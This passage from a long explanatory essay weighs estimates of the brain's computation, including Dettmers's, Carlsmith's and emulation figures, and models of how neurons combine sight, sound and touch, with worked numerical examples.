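The multiplication also gives odd results for particular cells. Dettmers describes each Purkinje cell in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, as having about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, with about ten branches per dendrite. With those numbers, the formula gives the brain's roughly 100 million Purkinje cells 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, nearly half the total for the whole brain, although they make up only about 0.1% of its neurons. Dettmers does say that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation, but he also says that the cortex carries out almost all of the important functions, and that vision and hearing are exceptions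 to the cerebellum's role. If so, most of his 10<sup>21</sup> has little to do with combining sight and sound.

### Dettmers's later argument about hardware

By 2021 Dettmers had gone further. Byrnes quotes him as saying human-level AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". In a December 2025 post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues for much the same conclusion without using his estimate of the brain's computation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can, and he insists that this should include physical work.

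Dettmers's argument now is about moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, and the resources this takes rise steeply with distance. He says performance per dollar on AI chips peaked in about 2018. Since then, he thinks, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as storing numbers with fewer digits. If each further gain in AI takes exponentially more resources and chips stop improving, the cost also rises exponentially. He expected useful scaling to continue for one or perhaps two more years.

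Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, a company that sells AI computing, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers leave much of the capacity of existing chips unused, and could gain another factor of ten by improving software and matching it better to hardware. Fu and Dettmers could both be right, since a chip may be close to its physical limits and still spend much of its time idle.

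The 2015 forecast has held up poorly, while the newer argument can't yet be judged in the same way. The data centre Colossus 2 has a theoretical performance of about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, more than Dettmers's estimate for the brain. He would object to this comparison because he measured computers by their practical performance, and the site would fall below his estimate if its practical performance were more than about 30% lower than the theoretical figure. It also uses less precise arithmetic than the supercomputers he considered. Even so, computers have almost closed a nearly two-million-fold gap with his estimate in 11 years.

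### A network trained to copy one neuron

Better evidence that neurons are complicated comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), by Beniaguev, Segev and London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They asked how large an artificial network must be to do what one cortical neuron does. They chose a large pyramidal cell from layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex.

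Neuroscience News' *Single Neurons Might Behave as Networks* explains that the researchers began with a set of differential equations that describes the electrical processes in different parts of a neuron. They fed this simulated cell, rather than a living one, patterns of activity at its synapses and computed its output. Then they trained artificial networks to predict that output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. The networks were convolutional in time, meaning that their filters slid along the recent history of the input.

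To copy one cortical neuron, the network needed seven layers in the 2020 version of the study and five to eight in the published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* reports that each of the seven layers had 128 units, and that a single unit was enough to copy a point neuron. *In the Spotlight*, from the university's brain research centre, ELSC, equates one cortical neuron to about 600 to 900 point neurons.

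Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors. When a signal reaches one, it passes much current only if the surrounding membrane is already excited, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of its neighbours. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) was enough. The cell still had its branching shape, so shape alone doesn't explain why the full cell needed a deeper network.

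Seven layers of 128 units have six sets of connections between them, each with 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, the network uses about 200,000 FLOP each millisecond, or 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s. One such network for each of the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would use roughly 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s in total, about 200 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Such networks would actually need more, because each filter covers more than one moment and the input layer has its own weights.

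There are several reasons not to accept that total for the brain. More than half of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. Each has only about four dendrites and 15 inputs, so few of these cells can need a seven-layer network to model them. Carlsmith's doubts about the networks fitted to the retina also apply here. A smaller network might be enough, and the rest of the brain may not need every pulse timed to the millisecond. ELSC itself leaves it to future work to determine which of these abilities the brain uses.

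The input also matters, because a cell may be capable of complicated responses that it rarely produces during an animal's normal behavior. *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons* models layer 5 cells that respond to touch on a rat's whiskers. It compares simple formulas for predicting when a cell will fire, and the best one weights each active synapse by its distance from the cell body and by how recently it was active. If a weighted sum like this is accurate enough for everyday touches, a deep network would be needed only for unusual ones.

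### How much detail an emulation includes

Estimates rise much further if a computer has to reproduce what goes on inside each cell. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels of detail that participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible.

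| Level | What the computer keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing strength of each synapse | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | All of that, plus voltages, currents and the opening of channels in each small section of each cell | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolome | All of that, plus the concentrations of the chemicals the cells use and make | 10<sup>25</sup> |

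Each step down in scale multiplies the computation required, because the computer has to divide each neuron into more pieces and track more quantities in each piece. The simulated cell that Beniaguev and colleagues copied belongs at the level of electrophysiology. Dettmers's 10<sup>21</sup> falls between the top two rows, although he meant it as the requirement for human-level intelligence, not for an emulation. A commenter on Byrnes's post said that Dettmers's analysis becomes much more reasonable if it is about whole brain emulation.

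Sandberg and Bostrom also projected when $1 million would buy enough computing power. They gave 2019 for a spiking network if supercomputer trends continued and 2042 if ordinary computer trends did. The earlier date was too optimistic. In 2020, V100 chips cost about $10,000 for 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so $1 million bought about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a hundredth of what they thought necessary. Their dates for the metabolome were 2044 and 2087, so someone who believes that intelligence depends on the chemistry inside cells should expect to wait decades longer than someone who believes it depends on firing alone.

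### Simulating a mechanism and doing its job

The strongest part of Byrnes's reply is that simulating how a thing works can take far more computation than doing what it does. He notes that brains produce regular oscillations with circuits of neurons so complicated that they have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, whereas a programmer can produce one with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave.

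Simulating the physics of a computer chip takes far more computation than the chip itself performs. A transistor in a computer acts as a switch that is either on or off, but its physics involves electric fields and charges moving through silicon. Suppose a program divides the transistor into 10,000 points, updates them 1,000 times during each switch, and spends 100 FLOP on each update. Simulating one change from off to on then takes 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP. A V100 chip has 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and runs at 10<sup>9</sup> cycles a second, so simulating it this way would take up to 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. The chip itself performs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The simulation could therefore need a computer roughly 10<sup>14</sup> times as fast as a V100, even though a V100 is fast enough to run the software written for it.

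According to a forum summary of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a network trained to copy a detailed simulation of a neuron runs about 2,000 times as fast as the simulation. It reproduces the cell's output without simulating channels or currents. If an even simpler network could do the job that the cell's output serves, it would save even more computation.

Byrnes also points out that people can learn to design rocket engines, although nothing in their evolutionary past resembled rocket engineering. He concludes that the brain's way of learning must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of other things. He doubts that such a method could be impossibly intricate, though he admits that this is an intuition and not a proof. What a person has learned may still be arbitrarily intricate.

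Dettmers anticipated some of this. He grants some truth to the comparison with flight, in which aeroplanes fly well without copying the details of a bird's wing, but he asks where to draw the line between the details that matter and those that don't. This is a fair question, and Byrnes's argument doesn't answer it. The transistor shows that detail can be irrelevant to the job, but engineers know what a transistor is for and designed it so that its physics could be ignored. Nobody designed dendrites, and evolution may have exploited any of their useful quirks.

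### What would show that dendrites matter

Experimenters could start by testing whether an animal's brain uses dendritic spikes for a particular task. They would have to suppress the spikes while leaving ordinary signalling at the synapses intact, then see whether the animal got worse at the task. Blocking every NMDA receptor with a drug wouldn't isolate the role of the spikes, because these receptors are also critical for learning, as Dettmers notes.

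Even a clear result would raise the estimate of what a machine needs only if researchers also showed that methods using less computation fail. They could give the same task to networks of point neurons and to networks with dendrite-like branches, and measure how much computation each needs to match the animal. If every successful network needed far more than Carlsmith's range implies, and the excess grew as the tasks got harder, the usual totals would be too low. If the networks with branches needed less computation than the point-neuron networks, the discovery would be useful to engineers, but it would make the brain easier to match.

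Neurons that combine the senses might seem likely to compute more than the usual estimates assume. Matching a voice to a pair of lips requires detecting that two things happen together, and NMDA receptors are good at detecting coincidences. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes simulations in which two inputs that arrived close together produced a much larger response in cells with these receptors, enough to make the cells fire. A dendritic branch that solves XOR could respond to a sound or a light alone but not to both together.

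But none of this is specific to combining the senses. The two inputs in those simulations could have been two edges in the same picture. Dettmers cites evidence that dendritic spikes in the visual system respond to an object's orientation, which takes only one sense. A supra-additive response doesn't require elaborate dendrites either. Suppose a point neuron fires when its total input reaches 10, and a sound and a light each contribute 6. The neuron fires only when both are present.

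To show that dendritic computation raises the share of the brain's work that goes into combining the senses, experimenters would have to compare cells that receive input from two senses with similar cells that receive input from one, and find that the branches of the first group do more complicated work. Without such a difference, dendritic computation would multiply the work of vision, hearing and planning as much as the work of combining the senses, so the brain's total would rise but that share would stay the same.

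## The view that combining the senses is a cheap computation

This view is compatible with almost any estimate of the whole brain's computation, from Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> to Dettmers's 10<sup>21</sup>, because it is about the small share of that total used to combine the senses. Once the brain has an estimate from each sense, merging them may take little more than an average that gives more weight to the less variable estimate, even though seeing a face and hearing a voice may each require a great deal of computation.

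### Reliability weighting

Suppose a person looks at a small block while holding it between finger and thumb. The block looks 50 mm high but feels 55 mm high. If the person judged its height many times, the visual estimates would have a standard deviation of 1 mm, meaning that about two-thirds would fall within 1 mm of their average, and the estimates from touch would have a standard deviation of 2 mm.

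Call the visual estimate *S*<sub>V</sub>, the estimate from touch *S*<sub>T</sub>, and the weight on vision *w*. The combined estimate is

*S* = *w* *S*<sub>V</sub> + (1 − *w*) *S*<sub>T</sub>

The variance of an estimate is its standard deviation squared. If the two senses err independently, the variance of the combined estimate is

*σ*² = *w*² *σ*<sub>V</sub>² + (1 − *w*)² *σ*<sub>T</sub>²

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

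*w* = (1/*σ*<sub>V</sub>²) / (1/*σ*<sub>V</sub>² + 1/*σ*<sub>T</sub>²)

Each sense therefore gets a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance, a quantity that researchers call its reliability. Here the reliabilities are 1 for vision and 1/4 for touch, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm

0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8 mm²

The combined estimate has a lower variance than vision alone, which has a variance of 1, even though touch is much less precise. A plain average would give 52.5 mm with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using vision alone. The benefit of combining the senses therefore depends on the weights. A computer that already has the weights needs only two multiplications and one addition to combine the two estimates.

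The formula assumes that neither sense is biased, that their errors are independent, and that both signals come from the same object, which the next section examines.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. They measured how much people's judgements of an object's height varied by sight alone and by touch alone. From these measurements they predicted how the same people would judge height using both senses, including when the image was too noisy for vision to get most of the weight. People's judgements came very close to the predictions. This is stronger evidence than a good fit usually is, because the weights came from the single-sense trials and the researchers could not adjust them afterwards. The result also suggests that sight usually dominates touch because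 it is usually more precise, not because the brain has a fixed preference for it.

Getting the weights is the harder part. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* points out that the weights have to change from moment to moment, because the precision of each sense depends on what a person is looking at and how. Tools also change the precision. If the jaws of a pair of tongs open twice as far as the hand does, any error in the hand's position produces twice the error in the estimated size. In the example above, the standard deviation for touch would rise from 2 mm to 4 mm, and its weight should fall from 0.2 to about 0.06. In the experiments with pliers and tongs, people did adjust their weights for such changes. If the brain had to work out each variance by comparing many samples, finding the weights would take far more computation than using them.

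### What neurons do with two signals

According to *The Neural Mechanisms of Visual and Vestibular Interaction in Self-Motion Perception*, macaques judging which way they were moving combined sight and balance about as well as the formula predicts. Single neurons in MSTd, a region of the cortex that responds to self-motion, were also about as precise as the formula predicts when they preferred the same direction for both senses.

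Meredith and Stein's recordings from the superior colliculus of cats are harder to explain with a simple average. These and later recordings revealed two regularities. The first, inverse effectiveness, is that a second sense boosts a neuron's response more when both signals are weak. This is useful because a cat gains more from combining a faint rustle with a faint movement than from combining a bark with the sight of a dog in plain view. The second, the spatial principle, is that a sound and a light in the same place strengthen each other's effect, while a sound far from the light can weaken the response.

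Neither regularity requires much arithmetic. In *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011) derive both from divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's activity is divided by the activity of the neurons around it. In their model, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, *E*, and responds with

*R* = *E*<sup>*n*</sup> / (*α*<sup>*n*</sup> + the average of *E*<sup>*n*</sup> over all the multisensory neurons)

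The exponent *n* is usually 2, and the constant *α* determines how strong the signals must be before the response levels off.

Suppose that *α* is 10 and, for simplicity, that every neuron has the same *E*. A weak sound or a weak light that contributes 1 produces a response of 1/101, or about 0.01, alone. Together they contribute 2 and produce 4/104, or about 0.038, which is nearly twice the sum of the separate responses. A strong sound or a strong light that contributes 30 produces 0.9 alone. Together they produce 0.97, a little over half the sum. The same neuron is supra-additive for weak signals and sub-additive for strong ones, with no change in its wiring.

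The division also explains the spatial principle. A light away from a neuron's preferred place adds little to that neuron's *E* but excites its neighbours, so the bottom of the fraction grows more than the top. From this, Ohshiro and colleagues made the unusual prediction that a signal that excites a neuron on its own can still reduce its response to a better signal from another sense. They reported this effect in macaques in *A neural signature of divisive normalization at the level of multisensory integration* (2017).

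Normalisation may also remove some of the difficulty of setting the weights. In MSTd, neurons seem to give more weight to vision as the moving picture becomes clearer. With an exponent of 1, Ohshiro and colleagues show that the apparent weight on balance is

(*α* + *k* *c*<sub>B</sub>) / (*α* + *k* (*c*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>V</sub>))

where *c*<sub>B</sub> and *c*<sub>V</sub> are the strengths of the balance and visual signals and *k* is a constant. The apparent weight on vision has the same form, with *c*<sub>V</sub> on top. If *α* and *k* are both 1 and the balance signal stays at 5, raising the visual signal from 2.5 to 10 lowers the apparent weight on balance from 0.71 to 0.38 and raises the one on vision from 0.41 to 0.69. No synapse has changed. The shared divisor has done the reweighting, and a computer needs to work it out only once for the whole population.

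Other researchers have used similar equations for other animals and other senses. *Integration of visual and whisker signals in rat superior colliculus* describes cells' responses to lights and whisker movements as a weighted sum divided by another weighted sum. *Multisensory suppressive neurons can implement Bayesian-like nonlinearly weighted sensory combination* reinterprets cells that fire less for two signals than for the stronger one alone. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for a light and 10 for a touch. If it averages the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it fires 18 times a second when they occur together. Meredith and Stein's measure would give this cell a score of −10%, which suggests that the senses are interfering with each other, even though the cell would be following the formula for reliability weighting.

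Several mechanisms can produce the same responses, so a model's good fit to the data doesn't show which one the brain uses. Ghosh and Butler point out that even simple model neurons, which add their inputs and pass the total through an S-shaped curve, can show inverse effectiveness and responses that range from sub-additive to supra-additive, so the division may be unnecessary. The disagreement hardly affects the amount of computation, since both mechanisms take only a few operations per neuron.

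### Detecting signals that rise and fall together

The brain also has to compare signals over time, as when a voice gets louder while a mouth opens. In 2016, Parise and Ernst proposed a mechanism for this, the multisensory correlation detector, which Ghosh and Butler describe. It is based on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, an older model of how animals see motion, which multiplies the signal from one point in the image by a delayed signal from a neighbouring point. The multisensory version smooths the sound and the picture with filters that respond to changes over time, then multiplies the results. The product is large when both signals rise at the same moment and small when one rises while the other is flat. By comparing differently filtered copies, the detector can also estimate which signal came first and by how much.

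The detector reproduces a wide range of results from experiments on people. Like people, it weights signals by their reliability when they are in time with each other, but not when they are out of time. A single detector also takes little computation. If its filters and multiplications took 20 FLOP per update and it updated 1,000 times a second, it would use 20,000 FLOP/s.

A brain comparing many sounds with many moving objects would need more than one detector. Comparing 1,000 channels of sound with 1,000 patches of the picture would take a million detectors, one for each pair, and 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. That is 1/50,000 of Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, but a hundred times what adding two populations of neurons might take.

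### Letting the spikes set the weights

In the account that requires the least computation, neurons only add. Ohshiro and colleagues describe an earlier theory in which each multisensory neuron sums the spikes (electrical pulses) arriving from its inputs, and this sum carries the best possible combined estimate. The theory requires spike counts to vary from trial to trial in a roughly Poisson distribution, as counts of independent random events do.

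Adding spike counts does the weighting because a clearer signal makes its neurons fire more. The block shows how. Suppose that each neuron prefers a particular size and that each of its spikes counts as a vote for that size. Vision, the steadier sense, produces 80 spikes centred on 50 mm, while touch produces 20 centred on 55 mm. Adding the two populations gives 100 spikes, and their average is

(80 × 50 + 20 × 55) / 100 = 51 mm

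which is the same answer as before. The variances match too. If single votes have a variance of 80 mm², the average of 80 votes has a variance of 1, the average of 20 has a variance of 4, and the average of 100 has a variance of 0.8. The brain never has to calculate a weight, because the reliability of each sense is already present in the number of spikes.

The cost is easy to illustrate. Suppose that a million neurons take part, that each needs two operations, and that each updates 100 times a second:

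10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 100 = 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s

This is a fifth of Moravec's estimate for one retina, and one five-millionth of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Divisive normalisation might take ten operations instead of two, which would raise the figure to 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s. All three numbers are guesses, so the calculation is only an illustration.

The number of neurons is the most doubtful assumption. The allowance of two operations also favors the view that combining the senses takes little computation, since a real neuron has thousands of synapses. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s covers 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, an average neuron accounts for 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s. A million neurons would then account for 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, which is fifty times the illustrative figure but only 1/100,000 of the total. A billion would account for 1%. Because the sum is simple, each neuron could need little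 computation to do its part in combining the senses, but we can't infer from this how many neurons do it.

Plain addition also explains less about neurons than normalisation does. Ohshiro and colleagues object that neurons which always sum their inputs can't produce the spatial principle or the changing weights in MSTd. The theory explains how a brain could combine the senses well with very little computation, though real brains seem to do something slightly more complicated.

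### Mice that add the evidence

*Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* (Coen, Sit and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct evidence that an animal combines sight and sound by adding. The researchers trained 17 mice to turn a steering wheel to show whether a striped pattern, a noise or both had appeared on the left or the right. The pattern ranged from invisible to high-contrast. When the sound and the pattern came from opposite sides, the researchers rewarded the mice at random, so the training did not favour either sense. On the easiest trials, with a clear pattern and a sound on the same side, the mice were right 96% of the time.

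If sound and sight give independent evidence, the best strategy is to add their log odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely one side is than the other:

log odds of right = *f*(visual evidence) + *g*(auditory evidence) + *b*

where *b* is any general leaning to one side. Suppose that a faint pattern makes the right twice as likely as the left and a sound makes it three times as likely. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so together they make it six times as likely, a probability of about 86%.

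With six adjustable numbers fitted to about 156,000 trials, this rule predicted the mice's choices as well as a model with 25, which gave every combination of pattern and sound its own response. When Coen and colleagues played a sound on one side and showed an equally persuasive pattern on the other, the mice chose each side about half the time, as the rule predicts. If one sense had overruled the other, the mice would have followed the stronger sense.

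The researchers also used a laser to briefly silence parts of the cortex. Silencing the visual cortex made the mice worse at responding to visual patterns but did not change their responses to sounds. Silencing the frontal cortex affected responses to both about equally. The researchers then recorded from 14,656 neurons in the frontal cortex and found that the secondary motor cortex carried the most information about the stimuli and the mouse's upcoming choice. A formula that added the effects of sight and sound predicted the firing of neurons there better than one that also let the two effects interact, because the extra term mostly fitted noise.

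Mice whose frontal cortex was silenced on both sides responded more slowly but chose the same sides as before, so other circuits can probably add sight and sound too. Neurons in the secondary motor cortex of untrained mice carried no detectable information about the pattern's position, and about a fifth of the mice never learned the task. The addition may therefore take little computation to perform but more to learn. In other experiments, though, where mice only had to notice that something had happened, sound dominated sight. Coen and colleagues suggest that this is because signals about a sound's onset reach the frontal cortex early and strongly.

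### Very small networks

Ghosh and Butler report that artificial networks with only two hidden neurons learned to perform multisensory tasks like those that experimenters give to people and animals. If such a network had two outputs and four inputs, one for a light and one for a sound on each side, it would have 12 connections. Each decision would take about 24 FLOP, counting one multiplication and one addition per connection.

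A network may not need training on two senses at once to combine them. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network that learned to judge the direction of movement from sight alone and from balance alone. When it first received both signals together, it was more accurate than with either alone. *From Near-Optimal Bayesian Integration to Neuromorphic Hardware* describes a model based on the superior colliculus that runs on a chip that imitates neurons.

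These networks have a large advantage because the experimenters give them the evidence in a convenient form. An input that stands for "sound on the left" spares the network the work an animal does to extract a direction from the vibrations at its two ears. This supports the view that combining the senses takes little computation, since the hard work is part of hearing, but only if each sense can finish its work without help from the others. In the noisy party described earlier, the listener uses the face to pick the voice out of the mixture, so hearing can't first produce a finished estimate for the brain to average.

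Adding also fails on some tasks. Suppose that food is on the right when a sound and a flash come from the same side, and on the left when they come from opposite sides. Neither signal alone indicates where the food is, so adding their evidence gives nothing. Ghosh and Butler describe a family of tasks that reach this extreme, in which anyone who beats chance must be doing something other than adding. But the alternative needn't take much computation. With right as +1 and left as −1, multiplying the two signals gives the side the food is on. The failure of addition is therefore a reason to doubt the additive formula, but only a weak reason to expect that combining the senses takes a lot of computation.

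### The senses use different coordinates

Coen and colleagues fixed the mice's heads in place, which made the task simpler than life outside the laboratory. Averaging two positions makes sense only if both are measured from the same point. The eye registers where an object's image falls on the retina, the ears locate sounds relative to the head, and touch registers a place on the skin. The relation between these positions changes whenever the eyes, head or arms move.

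Suppose a guest at a party hears a friend's voice 20 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The guest's eyes are turned 15 degrees to the right, so the friend's face appears 5 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze. Without accounting for the direction of the eyes, the guest would place the face and the voice 15 degrees apart. Adding the face's position on the retina to the direction of the eyes gives 5 + 15 = 20 degrees, which matches the direction of the voice.

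A computer that stores positions as numbers can easily convert them from one frame of reference to another. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) note in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions* that simple addition is fairly accurate for angles below about 40 degrees, though rotations in three dimensions do not strictly add up. The exact method multiplies a position by a three-by-three grid of numbers describing the rotation, which takes nine multiplications and six additions. Doing this for a million points 100 times a second would take 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s.

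Pouget and Sejnowski object that the brain represents an object's position with a population of neurons, not a pair of numbers. Each neuron responds most to objects in one patch of the retina and less to objects further away. To produce neurons that respond to places relative to the head, the brain has to turn one set of bell-shaped responses into another, and the new responses depend on retinal position and eye position in a way that no sum of separate contributions from each can match.

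They propose that neurons in the parietal cortex provide basis functions, simple building blocks that can approximate a complicated function when mixed in the right proportions, much as a mixture of pure tones can approximate other sounds. Each unit in their model multiplies two responses:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = exp(−(*r* − *r*<sub>i</sub>)² / 2*σ*²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(*e* − *e*<sub>i</sub>) / *T*))

The first part is a bell curve that peaks when the object's position on the retina, *r*, matches the unit's preferred position, *r*<sub>i</sub>. The second part is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the eye's position, *e*, passes a threshold, *e*<sub>i</sub>. The constants *σ* and *T* determine how wide the bell curve is and how gradually the S-shaped curve rises. A unit therefore responds strongly only when the object is near the unit's preferred position on the retina and the eye has turned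 past the threshold.

Pouget and Sejnowski combined 11 preferred positions with 11 thresholds to make 121 units, each of which computes a product. They adjusted the weights on these units using 441 pairs of retinal and eye positions, until a weighted sum came within 3% of the target response on average. One weighted sum gave a response to a place relative to the head, and another sum over the same units gave a response to a place on the retina. Once a brain had computed the 121 products, it could get many different responses from them with little extra computation.

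Recordings from monkeys give some support to this. In at least 71% of the parietal neurons in one sample, simple addition could not explain how retinal position and eye position interacted, and in 43% the interaction fitted multiplication.

The drawback is that the model needs a unit for every combination of values. If the network represents each signal with 20 values, two signals need 20 × 20 = 400 units, and each additional signal multiplies the number by 20. The last column below uses the earlier illustrative figure of two operations per unit, 100 times a second.

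| Signals | Units | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 8 × 10<sup>4</sup> |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 6 | 64 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 9 | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 12 | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

With six signals, the computation is still a tiny part of Carlsmith's estimate. With nine, the network needs about five times as many units as the brain has neurons, and with twelve, the computation exceeds the whole range he considers plausible. An ordinary task can involve this many signals. An object's place on the retina has two dimensions, the eye turns in at least two, and the head turns in three, for a total of at least seven. Guiding a hand to the object adds the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist.

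### Avoiding a unit for every combination

The brain has only about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, too few to represent every combination of signals in a task like this. It must either combine only a few signals at a time or use a method that needs fewer neurons.

A network could use fewer units by working in stages. It could combine retinal position with eye position to get a place relative to the head, then combine that with head position to get a place relative to the body, and so on. With one dimension per signal, six signals would take five stages of 400 units each, or 2,000 units instead of 64 million. Real positions have more dimensions, so each stage would be larger, but each extra signal would still add one stage rather than multiply the total number of units.

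Pouget and Sejnowski doubt that the brain uses this scheme, partly because researchers had found few neurons outside one parietal area that responded to places relative to the head. Their doubt matters less for estimating how much computation a machine needs than it does for biology, because an engineer can build a machine that works in stages even if the brain doesn't.

*Beyond Divisive Normalization* (2025) argues that all earlier models suffer from the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth shown in the table above, and that nobody understands well how the brain would carry out the division in Ohshiro and colleagues' model. It proposes instead a network of several layers in which signals travel only forwards and each unit simply adds its inputs. After training on the mathematically best answers, the network combined signals in different coordinates almost optimally. It also showed inverse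 effectiveness and the other classic regularities, and behaved much like neurons in the ventral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that combines the senses. Its connections did not need the orderly arrangement that explicit division requires.

Pouget and Sejnowski proved that units which only sum a function of retinal position and a function of eye position can't do the job. They also point out that a network with purely linear hidden units would fail. The newer model probably avoids this limit because its units presumably apply a nonlinear function to each sum, which can supply the missing multiplication. Squaring the sum of *r* and *e*, for instance, gives *r*² + 2*re* + *e*², and the middle term contains their product. Several layers of such units can build up the interactions that a task requires without representing every possible combination.

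The researchers trained the network on correct answers they had calculated, which no animal has. The result shows what such a network can do with the right connections, but not how a brain would find them. In *Learning Multisensory Integration and Coordinate Transformation via Density Estimation*, Makin, Fellows and Sabes (2013) suggest that a brain could do so by learning the statistics of the incoming signals, including which combinations tend to occur together. They show that one network can learn both to integrate the senses and to convert between coordinates this way. A baby gets the sort of data this learning needs when it watches its own hand while feeling where the hand is.

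Alignment may therefore also take little computation, at least for a small number of signals, but there is little evidence for larger numbers. Ghosh and Butler note that most studies combine only two senses, and they suggest measuring how much models have to grow as researchers add more. If doubling the number of signals requires roughly two or four times as many units, the computation needed to combine the senses stays small even for a body with many joints. If each new signal still multiplies the size of the best network anyone can find, the computation stays small only for tasks about as simple as those in the laboratory.

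## The view that combining the senses is hard in principle

Averaging the estimates from two senses makes sense only if both are about the same thing. If a guest at a party averaged the position of one friend's face with the position of another friend's voice, the guest would look at a spot between the two friends. Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, distinguish two problems: working out which signals come from the same object, and combining the ones that do. Reliability weighting deals only with the second problem. People who think the task is hard in principle usually mean the first, which researchers call multisensory causal inference.

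*Changing the Tendency to Integrate the Senses* gives the example of a video call in which two or more people speak at once. A viewer has to match each voice to the right face before using the lips to make out the words, and has to leave a voice unmatched if the speaker is off screen. On this view, the matching becomes intractable as the number of voices and faces grows.

### One source or two

With one flash and one sound there are only two possibilities: they came from one source or from two. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, worked out how an ideal observer would weigh them. The probability that there was one source is

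*P* = *p* *L*<sub>1</sub> / (*p* *L*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) *L*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *p* is the observer's prior probability that both signals came from a single source. *L*<sub>1</sub> is how likely the two apparent positions are if one source produced both signals, and *L*<sub>2</sub> is how likely they are if two sources did.

To get *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub>, the model assumes that sources tend to be near straight ahead, with a standard deviation of *σ*<sub>P</sub>, and that vision and hearing add errors of their own, with standard deviations of *σ*<sub>V</sub> and *σ*<sub>A</sub>. Two separate sources can be anywhere relative to each other. A single source makes the two apparent positions vary together, since both signals start from the same place. If the flash appears at exactly 0° and the sound at *x*<sub>A</sub>, the ratio works out as

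*L*<sub>1</sub> / *L*<sub>2</sub> = √(*ab* / *D*) × exp(−½ *x*<sub>A</sub>² (*a* / *D* − 1 / *b*))

where *a* = *σ*<sub>V</sub>² + *σ*<sub>P</sub>², *b* = *σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>P</sub>² and *D* = *ab* − *σ*<sub>P</sub>⁴.

Suppose the standard deviations are 2° for vision, 8° for hearing and 15° for the positions of sources, and that the observer starts with even odds. Then *a* is 229, *b* is 289 and *D* is 15,556. For a sound at 5°, the ratio is 2.06 × 0.87 = 1.79, so the probability of a single source is 1.79 / 2.79, or about 0.64. For a sound at 25°, the ratio is 0.061 and the probability falls to about 0.06. A single source and separate sources are equally likely when the sound is at about 11°. Even when the sound seems to come from the same place as the flash, the probability of a single source is only 0.67, because hearing is too imprecise to rule out a coincidence.

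The observer then has to say where the sound was. If the sound at 5° certainly shared a source with the flash, the best estimate would be 0.3°, almost on top of the flash. If it certainly didn't, the best estimate would be 3.9°. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

0.64 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 3.9 = 1.6°

The same calculation gives 18.4° for the sound at 25°, compared with 19.5° if the observer ignored the flash. A nearby flash therefore shifts the sound's estimated location by more than 2° and a distant one by only about 1°, although simple averaging would predict a much bigger shift for the distant one.

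People do much the same. Körding and colleagues played sounds and showed flashes to 19 people at five positions, from 10° left to 10° right, and asked them to report where each was. The model, with four adjustable numbers, explained 97% of the variation in 250 data points, whereas a model that always merged the two signals explained 56%. The fitted standard deviations for vision and hearing were 2.1° and 9.2°, close to those in the example. The fitted prior probability of a single source was 28%, so people leaned towards keeping the signals separate.

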